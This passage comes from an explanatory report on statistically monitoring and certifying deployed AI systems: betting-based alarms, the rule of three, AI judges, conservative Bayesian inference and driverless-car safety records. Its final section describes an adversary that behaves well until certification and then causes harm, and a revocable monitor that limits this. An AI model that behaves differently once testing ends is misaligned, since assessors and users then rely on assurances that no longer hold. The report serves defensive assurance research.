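The alarm test assumes the system is safe and looks for evidence against that assumption. If it raises no alarm, the company may simply have collected too little evidence to notice a problem. For example, an assistant that leaks in 2% of its outputs, four times the limit, has a 13% chance of producing 100 clean outputs in a row.

To support a positive claim, the company has to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the leak rate is at least 0.5%, and try to disprove it. It does this by reversing the sign of the bet, so that each factor becomes 1 + λ(θ − x). Clean outputs now increase the total. The largest possible bet is 1 ÷ (1 − θ), or about 1.005, and with that bet every clean output multiplies the total by 1 ÷ 0.995. After n clean outputs and no leaks, the total reaches 20 when

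(1 ÷ 0.995)ⁿ ≥ 20, which requires n ≥ 598

The company needs 598 outputs with no leaks to support a leak rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The method suits failures common enough to appear in samples of this size. Very rare failures and adaptive attackers require other kinds of evidence.

With the maximum bet, a single leak permanently reduces the total to zero. A company that expects an occasional leak should bet less. With a bet of 0.5, a clean output multiplies the total by 1.0025 and a leak roughly halves it. The company then needs 1,200 clean outputs instead of 598, but it can make up for each leak with about 276 more clean outputs.

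The table applies these methods to 598 clean outputs and the two versions of ACME's result, again assuming a perfect scanner. The bound that holds for any number of looks comes from a confidence sequence whose bets are spread evenly over leak rates from 0% to 2%.

| Result | 95% upper bound, one planned look | 95% upper bound, any number of looks | Total against "the system is unsafe", bet of 0.5 |
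|---|---|---|---|
| 0 leaks in 598 outputs | 0.50% | 0.91% | 4.5 |
| 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs | 0.77% | 1.15% | 1.5 |
| 30 leaks in 10,000 outputs | 0.41% | 0.52% | 70 |

A bound that stays valid however often the results are checked is looser than one for a single planned check. With 30 leaks in 10,000 outputs, the bound for one planned check is comfortably under the 0.5% limit, while the bound for any number of checks is just over it. The betting test still reaches 70, far above the required 20, because it tests only whether the rate is below 0.5%, whereas the confidence sequence has to allow for every possible rate. ACME therefore benefits from deciding beforehand which claim it wants to support and how it will bet.

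After three leaks in 1,000 outputs, ACME still doesn't know whether its assistant meets the limit and needs to check more outputs. The total against "unsafe" is only 1.5, and the total for an alarm test with a bet of 3 would be close to zero. ETSI's documentation rules allow only three conformity statuses: compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. Srivastava's "unresolved" would describe this result better.

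Timans and colleagues allow the data in their alarm test to shift in any way, but they point out that the reversed test gives a lasting guarantee only if the data keep coming from the same source. If the phone company's total against "unsafe" reaches 20 in May, it supports a claim about the assistant that was running in May. When a new model arrives in June, the total has to go back to 1. If staff review 20 outputs a week, they need 30 weeks to collect 598, and the system may well change before they finish. The company would have to review more outputs after each change or go without statistical support for a safety claim for part of the year.

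If a system drifts gradually, the company can still calculate an upper bound on the system's average leak rate so far, because some confidence sequences allow the true rate to vary. But an average can hide a recent increase. A leak rate of 0.1% for eleven months and 1% in the twelfth averages less than 0.2% over the year.

### How quickly monitors detect a problem

Timans and colleagues tested their alarm on image recognition and on data from ageing ship gas turbines. In one test, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 classified land use in images from 2013 to 2017, shown in chronological order. They allowed an error rate of 10% and a 10% chance of a false alarm. Tracking the average error rate gave the earliest warnings but too many false ones. Among the methods that kept false alarms under control, the betting product was the fastest.

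It can still be slow to raise an alarm when a system fails after a long good record. With a constant bet of 3, the total shrinks to less than a millionth of its starting value after 1,000 clean outputs. If the assistant then starts leaking in 2% of outputs, the alarm needs about 1,200 more outputs than it would from a fresh start. Timans and colleagues show that delays can grow in this way the later a failure begins. One remedy is to choose the bets using only recent results, but this makes false alarms more likely if those results are misleading.

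Another remedy is to start a new running product after every observation and add all the products together, which statisticians call the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A long good record then doesn't lower the products that started recently. But the guarantee is weaker, because the company can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. It can only guarantee a minimum average time until the first one.

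*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of guarantee. Its method compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the monitor bets against that and raises an alarm if its winnings grow too large. The method also adjusts for harmless changes in the inputs. For example, if a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and begins admitting more young adults, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases involving young adults. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the method to adjust. If only the main monitor does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new strain of bacteria is more dangerous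 to children.

Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly WATCH detected harmful changes in three datasets, repeating each test 200 times. They compared it with an existing method that tracks the error rate directly. The table shows how many observations after the change each method needed, on average, to detect it.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Tracking the error rate, same guarantee | WATCH, at least 20,000 observations on average before a false alarm | Tracking the error rate, same guarantee |
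|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict guarantee, but under the weaker one it had a clear advantage on only one dataset. Even the large differences should be interpreted with care, because the two methods test different claims. WATCH tests for changes that its adjustments can't explain, whereas the other method tests for an error rate above a limit. For the phone company, an alarm from WATCH would mean that the company's old evidence may no longer apply, but it would not establish that the leak rate had passed 0.5%.

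The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out a condition from its main theorem, and the researchers later found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new case does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The researchers say this condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results stand.

Xu also distinguishes a system that has changed from one that has become unacceptable, in a study of mortgages. Using records of 1.3 million loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, Xu followed models that predict which borrowers will repay their loans early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once and a model will predict too few early repayments, even if it still ranks the loans well. Xu separated the two effects by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and testing only whether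 the model had picked out the right loans. The test measures a slope, meaning how strongly the model's scores relate to whether borrowers repay early.

Xu first replayed the records as if the slope had never changed. For a model retrained every year, this reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in the ranking score between 2004 and 2015, and 70% between 2016 and 2025. These estimates are rough (the intervals are 57–100% and 48–100%), but they suggest that most of the variation on a bank's dashboard would have appeared even if the model had worked equally well throughout.

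Xu ran two tests from January 2016 on a model left unchanged after 2015. The first, an e-process, would raise an alarm if the slope fell below 0.646, a boundary based on the earlier performance of the annually retrained model, but it never raised one. The second compared confidence sequences started in different months and raised an alarm if no single slope fitted them all. It signalled a drop in April 2018, more than two years after monitoring began. When Xu simulated the same period with a constant slope, the second test gave a false signal in fewer than 2% of runs. The model had probably changed, but its average slope over the whole period was 0.76, so the results could still support a claim that it was good enough, though not that it was unchanged. The delay in detecting the drop can't be measured because nobody knows when the true slope began to fall.

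Xu's tests assume that borrowers' decisions in the same month are independent, given the model's scores and that month's general conditions. The tests also depend on learning promptly which borrowers repaid.

### When the right answer comes late

Many organisations don't get answers that quickly. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and the discovery of its true outcome the "blind period". Customers usually report card fraud after days or weeks. Insurance claims and the outcomes of medical treatment can take months or years to settle. The phone company may learn of a leak only when someone complains, and a customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out.

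Treating these unknown cases as clean gives false assurance. Suppose the company counts 598 replies as clean because none has led to a complaint. If only half of all leaks lead to a complaint by the time of the count, the evidence supports a leak rate below 1%, not below 0.5%. Waiting until the outcomes are known is safer, but the result is then out of date. With a 60-day wait, a calculation at the end of February describes the system as it was in December.

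Companies therefore often watch proxies, which are immediately available measurements that may indicate a problem. These include shifts in the inputs, which ETSI's sales forecaster measures with the population stability index, changes in the model's confidence, and disagreements between models. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, after adding artificial drift to the data and hiding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every case in which the inputs had changed, but missed the cases in which the same kinds of transactions had become more or less likely to be fraudulent.

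A monitor that sees only inputs can't detect a failure that leaves those inputs looking the same, however well it is tuned. The phone company might get the same questions in July as in June, but a new rule in July might bar customers from seeing their spouse's bills. Replies that were correct in June would then be leaks, and the input statistics wouldn't show it. Proxies such as input statistics also raise alarms over harmless changes, such as a wave of questions about a new tariff that the assistant answers well. They can usefully trigger a reassessment, but they can't support a claim about the leak rate by themselves.

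Some tools estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a fraud detector gives 100 transactions a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the tool assumes that about 90 of them are. This works as long as the model's probabilities match reality. Solozobov points out that they stop matching when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, and that the tool then usually overestimates the model's performance, which makes it least reliable when the company most needs a warning.

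### Judges that make mistakes

For a chatbot, the delay can often be avoided by having people or another AI model read the replies. People are slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use an AI judge, which makes errors of its own. If the judge detects a share s of real leaks and wrongly flags a share f of clean replies, the true leak rate can be calculated from the share q that it flags:

true rate = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

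When failures are rare, a small error in f, the judge's false-alarm rate, can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose the assistant leaks in 0.3% of 10,000 replies, and the judge detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean replies. The judge will flag about 27 leaks and 100 clean replies, or 1.27% of all replies. The formula correctly converts this to a leak rate of 0.3%. But if the company believes that f is 1.1% instead of 1%, it will calculate a leak rate of 0.19%. To use the formula safely, the company would need to know f to within a few hundredths of a percentage point and measure it again whenever the judge's model changes.

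Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, found a way to use an AI judge without knowing its error rates beforehand. People check a small random sample of outputs, the judge checks those as well as many more, and the difference between them on the shared sample corrects the judge's overall result:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the other outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the shared sample)

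If the judge flags 0.2% of 10,000 replies, and people checking a separate sample of 500 replies find five leaks (1.0%) where the judge flags two (0.4%), the estimated leak rate is 0.2% + 1.0% − 0.4% = 0.8%. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. To avoid bias, the sample must be drawn at random from the same period. If people checked only the replies the judge flagged, they would never see the leaks it missed.

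Zhang and colleagues turned these estimates into a confidence sequence for the average error rate since monitoring began. Their method raises an alarm when the lower end of the sequence rises above the permitted level, which is the error rate measured before release plus a tolerance. In their main test, a small language model answered questions from existing exams, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. From step 200, they gave it harder questions. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method using only the human-checked answers.

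That is a modest saving. In a similar test with increasingly noisy images, the method detected the problem after about 160 steps instead of 200, and a method that used no human labels didn't detect it at all. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, at step 450 on average with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. The tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for an alarm that might take a product offline, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays. Exam questions also have a known right answer, while people may disagree about whether a reply disclosed personal data.

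### Conversations that depend on each other

The calculation with 598 clean outputs assumes that each output provides new information, which is often untrue of a chatbot's replies. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed language model should be treated as a process in which each exchange depends on the ones before it, because users react to earlier replies and tools feed results back into the conversation. Many statistical guarantees assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which Xie considers hard to justify for such systems.

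Dependence between results can greatly weaken a positive claim. Suppose the 598 clean replies came from 60 conversations, and the assistant tends either to leak throughout a conversation or not at all. The company then has only about 60 independent observations, which support a leak rate below 4.9% instead of 0.5%. It can avoid this mistake by counting conversations instead of replies. To claim that fewer than one conversation in 200 contains a leak, it would need 598 clean conversations.

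The alarm test of Timans and colleagues works better here because it doesn't require independent observations. It requires only that the chance of a leak in each output, given everything that happened before it, stays within the limit. But if a persistent caller has nearly talked the assistant into revealing an address, that chance may exceed the limit for a few replies even if the overall rate is within it. The company has to decide whether it wants an alarm in that case. The condition that Prinster and colleagues added to their theorem is harder to meet in a conversation, because the order of earlier messages often affects the next reply.

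Xie recommends scoring each completed interaction, for example for reliability or safety, and watching the scores over time for a lasting shift. After an alarm, the company might have to suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them for the changed system. Xie's article does not test this programme on a deployed model.

### Watching many measures at once

The phone company will probably monitor leaks, wrong answers, rude replies and many other things, each perhaps in several languages. An always-valid test controls false alarms over time for only one measure. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

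Timans and colleagues monitored many possible settings of a model at once, but their guarantee covers each setting separately, and they don't consider corrections for watching many. A company that keeps switching to whichever setting looks best therefore has no guarantee for its choice. For 20 measures, a simple correction is to raise the alarm threshold for each from 20 to 400, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% even if the measures are related. Alternatively, the company can average the 20 running totals and trigger an alarm when the average reaches 20. This is faster if several measures get slightly worse at once, but someone then has to find out which ones caused the alarm.

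The company needs no such correction to claim that all 20 measures are within their limits, provided it makes the claim only when each measure has passed its own test at the 5% level. A measure that was really outside its limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of making the claim falsely is also at most 5%. The correction becomes necessary if the company reports only the measures that passed, because each of the 20 tests is then another chance to report an unsafe measure as safe. The same applies to groups of customers. To claim that the assistant leaks in fewer than 0.5% of its replies in each of ten languages, the company needs at least 598 replies without a leak in every language, or 5,980 in total, and the least common language will take the longest to reach 598.

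## Can a good operating record show that serious failures are rare?

A good operating record can show that failures are uncommon, but showing that they are extremely rare takes a record about three times as long as the claimed interval between failures. The phone company can collect enough clean replies within months to support a claim about ordinary leaks. For failures that kill people, the required record is often longer than anyone can collect before a system goes into service, so the rest of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

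### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

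p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the phone company's claim of a leak rate below 0.5%, it gives 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 clean replies, close to the 598 the company needed. A claim ten times stricter needs a record ten times as long, and a single failure lengthens the required record by more than half.

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. Civil aviation requires its most critical equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim that equipment meets this requirement. That would take one copy of the equipment about 342,000 years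 of continuous operation, or 1,000 copies about 342 years.

### What driverless cars have logged

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

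Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since covered the smaller distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it passed 275 million in July. But the distance supports RAND's claim only if nobody died. With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human average. One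 death would raise the bound to 1.7. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

More frequent events are much easier to measure. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three instead of 58. Chance could explain some of that difference, but even the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 87% below the human figure. Waymo itself calculated the human figure from police reports and raised it by 32% for injury crashes that drivers never report, so part of the result depends on that correction.

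Outside researchers have checked a smaller part of the record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US car insurers, examined about 50 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

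The total also combines cities with very different amounts of evidence. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even with no deaths in Atlanta, the miles driven there would give an upper bound of 56 deaths per 100 million miles, about 50 times the human average. Using the Phoenix miles as evidence about Atlanta requires an argument that the two cities are alike in the ways that affect safety.

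Lorenzo Strigini defended RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but he noted that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If a company updates its cars' software during those miles, its record combines data from several systems.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Testing many copies at once is of limited help. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Running 10,000 copies until the first failure would take 114 years on average, and engineers would learn little about the failure rate from that single failure.

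Running tests faster than real time can help if the system makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli assumed that one test takes a tenth of a second. Testing a flight controller that receives ten inputs per second would then take more than a million years, while testing a system that receives one input a day to the same target would take 1.3 years. Many AI systems are closer to the one-input-a-day system, because a laboratory can generate a year's worth of a doctor's questions in minutes. However, someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, and for text that usually takes much longer than producing the answer.

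Developers might instead fix each fault as they find it and predict the reliability of the repaired system. But frequent faults show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experiment with six small programs to the aviation target. By their estimate, finding the last fault in one program would take 340,000 years.

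A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Evidence collected before the repair cannot rule out such a fault, because the software did not yet contain it.

They also calculated what to expect from a system that has worked perfectly so far. Assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer knows nothing beforehand, so that every possible rate is equally likely. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

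P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for a year without failing has even odds of working for another year. Its chance of working for ten more years is 1 in 11, and the observer can be 95% confident only that it will work for the next 19 days. The observer must see a billion hours without failure before the odds of a billion more are even.

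Prior knowledge improves the odds. In the simplest version of their model, it acts like extra failure-free hours, b, which the observer adds to the hours observed:

P(no failure for a further t) = (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

If a regulator wants even odds of a million more hours without failure after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, b has to be 999,000, so the regulator must have been almost convinced before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such strong beliefs need scientific support and seldom have it. A development team's good reputation provides little of that support. If its method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success in the next one is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%, which is far too low for a claim about a billion hours.

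The limit described in the 1993 paper depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for collecting more, and it changes with technology. Later writers often credited the paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident that a system fails in at most one of 10,000 uses. The method then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result after testing.

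Littlewood and colleagues show that, for a statement of this kind, the worst case involves just two possible failure rates. One is the rate the assessor named, y, and the other is some higher rate z. In the example, y is 0.0001 and has a probability of 0.9, so z has a probability of 0.1. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next trial fails is at most

[0.9 × y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [0.9 × (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

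with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. A very bad system would almost certainly have failed during the tests. The most worrying value of z is therefore bad enough to matter but low enough for the system to have passed by luck.

Before any tests, the bound is 10%, because the assessor has not excluded a system that always fails. After 1,000 clean trials, it falls to 0.014%. An observer who started with no knowledge would put the chance at 0.1% after the same trials, so the assessor's modest belief has lowered the result by a factor of about seven. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.0104%, and it can never fall below the 0.01% she named at the start. To get a lower bound, she needs a further belief, such as some confidence that the system has no faults.

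The result can be trusted only as far as the belief it relies on. Littlewood and colleagues mention compliance with the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, as a possible reason for 90% confidence, but they do not endorse that reasoning. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what compliance shows about a system's reliability.

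The basic method also assumes that trials are independent, but replies from the same conversation are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a version for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

### Precursors, targeted simulation and evidence from design

Serious failures often begin with smaller, more frequent events, and a company can learn from these. Suppose the phone company's language model writes a reply containing another person's data 1% of the time, and the filter has caught all 300 details that staff planted to test it. By the rule of three, the filter misses fewer than 1% of them. A customer sees a leak only if the model writes one and the filter misses it, so the leak rate is below 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. To support the same claim directly, the company would need 30,000 clean replies. The estimate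 from the filter test holds only if the planted details are as hard to recognise as real ones.

Waymo's figures show how wrong a forecast from precursors can be. Among human drivers, about 5.7% of crashes with injuries were serious or fatal. At that rate, about ten of the roughly 182 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have been serious or fatal, but about three were. The forecast was too high in this case, but it could be too low for a system that has few minor crashes and an occasional disastrous one. Kalra and Paddock noted that driverless cars might also crash in ways that human drivers do not, for example after a cyberattack. Minor collisions would not help predict such crashes.

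Testers can also look for rare failures instead of waiting for them. DNV (2026) points out that ordinary testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful scenarios. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a caller who pretends to be a customer's relative. A random sample of 600 conversations would probably contain none. If testers stage 600 such calls and the assistant never leaks, its leak rate in these calls is below 0.5%, so such calls add less than one leak per two million conversations to the overall rate. Random sampling would require six million conversations without a leak to support the same claim.

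This saving applies only to the kind of call that the testers staged. The company also has to show that the other 9,999 conversations are safe, and 600 clean random conversations support only the claim that their leak rate is below 0.5%. Targeted testing therefore needs a further argument that the danger is concentrated in the situations tested.

Simulation makes it practical to run many more tests, but it adds a new source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and said the important question then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, a billion simulated miles cannot raise confidence about the real road above 95% without other evidence.

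Design can supply some of the missing evidence. However, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses are likely to fail together more often than once in a million. Separately written versions of the same program often failed together in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, because an input that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the other.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way round the problem that uses two safeguards. One is complex and does the full job, and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Assessors multiply the failure rate of the complex safeguard by the probability that the simple one is faulty. For example, suppose the phone company's model requests another customer's record in one of 1,000 conversations, and the engineers are 99% sure that the server's login check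 has no faults. The chance that the assistant opens the wrong record in a conversation is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

The multiplication is safe because a faultless check never fails, however badly the model behaves, and the calculation treats a faulty check as if it failed every time. So nobody has to measure how often the model and the check fail together. But the 99% is a judgement, and the engineers' doubts about the two parts must be independent. If both parts relied on the same mistaken idea of who owns an account, the result would be too optimistic.

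*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered design for AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as answer questions. One layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, another checks that conditions are suitable, and a third controls how the agent acts. Every layer has to hold, so the guaranteed probability of safety is lower for the whole system than for each layer. If each layer holds with a probability of 0.99, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least 0.97. The paper includes no measured probabilities, and it lists estimating probabilities from dependent records and dealing with changes after release as unsolved problems.

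### How much of version 1's record counts for version 2

Littlewood and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much the record of a system's old version should count after an update. The assessor has confidence 1 − α that the old version's failure rate is at most some value p, and confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, her doubts about these two beliefs do not overlap, so her confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most p is only c − α.

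Suppose the phone company's records make an assessor 99% sure that the old assistant leaked in at most one in 1,000 conversations, and she is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. She can then be at least 89% sure (90% − 1%) that the new assistant meets the same limit. Before any tests, the method treats the remaining 11% as the chance that the new assistant leaks in every conversation. Conversations with it that contain no leaks quickly make that implausible.

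The table shows the highest probability that the next conversation contains a leak. The last column is for an observer who ignores the old record and treats every leak rate as equally likely.

| Clean conversations with the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
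| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record is most useful in the first days after an update. After ten clean conversations with the new version, it improves the estimate at least sixteenfold. After 1,000, the new version's record is enough to support the same conclusion. The conservative bound then stops improving, because the assessor made no claim about rates lower than one in 1,000. The last column keeps falling only because it assumes some chance of very low leak rates, which the assessor has not claimed.

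The assessor could get below this floor if she had some confidence that the old system was perfect. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, 50% confidence in perfection and 90% confidence that the replacement is no worse give a bound of 0.0037% after 10,000 clean trials. Some confidence in perfection may be reasonable for a short login check that engineers have analysed completely, but not for a language model that has already made mistakes.

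Old evidence also becomes less useful with each update. If the assessor was 99% confident that the original version met the limit, and is 90% sure that each update is no worse than the version before it, her confidence that the fifth update still meets the limit could be as low as 0.99 − 5 × 0.10, or 0.49. After ten updates, it could be zero. A company that releases a new version every month therefore needs fresh evidence throughout the year, even if each release looks like a small improvement.

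Even if the company were certain that the new version is better, it could not reuse the old version's figures unchanged. If the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 10% of uses, and the update halved any failure rate, then the new system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 5% of uses. After 20 trials of the new system without a failure, its expected failure rate would be 1.1% using the old system's figures and 1.3% using the correct ones. Twenty clean trials are strong evidence against a 10% failure rate but much weaker evidence against 5%, so the same clean record can leave a higher expected failure rate for the better system.

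The difference can be much larger after long testing. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system has an average failure rate of about one in 1,000, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 clean trials, the conservative bound is 0.0026%. Starting from the old system's figures would give 0.0009%, about a third as much.

### Adversaries who wait for the certificate

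All of these methods assume that a system's past behaviour is a fair sample of its future behaviour. An adversary can break that assumption by staying inactive until testing ends. Car makers have done something similar with software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) proves how much harm this tactic can allow.

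The theorem applies to a system that an assessor tests and then certifies, under these conditions:

- The adversary can see that the assessor has issued the certificate before choosing what to do next.
- The assessor cannot revoke the certificate and does not inspect the system afterwards.
- While the adversary is inactive, everything the assessor can observe follows the same pattern as it would without an adversary.
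- The adversary keeps its access after certification and can then cause a harmful event with probability v in each use.

Let S₀ be the trial at which the assessor would certify the system if nobody attacked it, and let n be the total number of uses, including the tests. An adversary who waits for the certificate and then acts causes, on average,

v × E[max(n − S₀, 0)]

harmful events after certification. E stands for the average over the possible certification times. The proof is short. Until the certificate appears, the assessor sees the same thing with or without the adversary, so the certificate arrives at the same time in both cases. Every later use then carries the probability v.

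A corollary covers certificates that allow a fixed number of uses, H. Suppose a harmless system would pass with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and that without the adversary a harmful event would occur with probability p in each use, where p is less than v. The adversary can then cause at least this many extra harmful events on average:

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Suppose the phone company's certificate allows 10,000 conversations without further checks. An adversary can make the assistant leak in 10% of conversations, compared with 0.5% normally, and a sound assistant passes the tests 95% of the time. The adversary can then cause about 900 extra leaks on average (10,000 × 0.095 × 0.95).

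The theorem covers assessors who choose their tests at random or adapt them as results arrive. Longer tests and better statistics cannot reduce the 900 if sound systems still pass as often and the certificate still allows 10,000 unchecked conversations. The result is consistent with the guarantees of ordinary statistical tests, which limit the chance of certifying a system that behaves badly during the tests, because the adversary behaves badly only afterwards.

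Continued observation and the power to revoke the certificate remove two of the theorem's conditions. Singh analyzed a monitor that, like an e-process, builds up evidence with each observation and permanently withdraws permission when the evidence is strong enough. Singh proved that under this monitor, the number of harmful events beyond those expected at a reference rate fixed in advance can grow only roughly with the square root of the number of uses. A hundred times as many uses would allow about ten times as many extra events, apart from a slowly growing factor.

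In an experiment with AI agents, the monitor reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and its current reading. The agents also completed fewer tasks, because a revoked system stops working. The proof and the experiment both rely on a trustworthy record of whether each use caused harm, and the phone company often lacks one.

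## Who practises continuous AI assurance, and what have they found?

Hospitals, banks and software teams practise parts of continuous AI assurance, while standards bodies, regulators and audit firms try to shape how they do it. The best evidence that it works comes from a hospital group whose monitoring caught two AI tools that had stopped receiving images. Most other studies show only that someone can build a monitoring tool.

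### The people and organisations involved

The organisations that run AI systems usually do the daily work of assurance, because they hold the data. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, an in-house team looks after 17 algorithms the clinic developed for medical images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team does this with ordinary business software. Splunk emails engineers when a program crashes, Tableau charts how often each algorithm runs, and ServiceNow collects fault reports from staff. A committee also requires a yearly review of every algorithm.

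Standards bodies write methods for continuous AI assurance, and ETSI's specification is the most detailed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report in March 2026, AI 800-4, that lists the difficulties of monitoring AI systems but does not give a procedure.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, APRA (2026), supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. In an April letter, it told them that monitoring of AI should be "continuous and proportionate to the criticality of the use case". When it released the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage.

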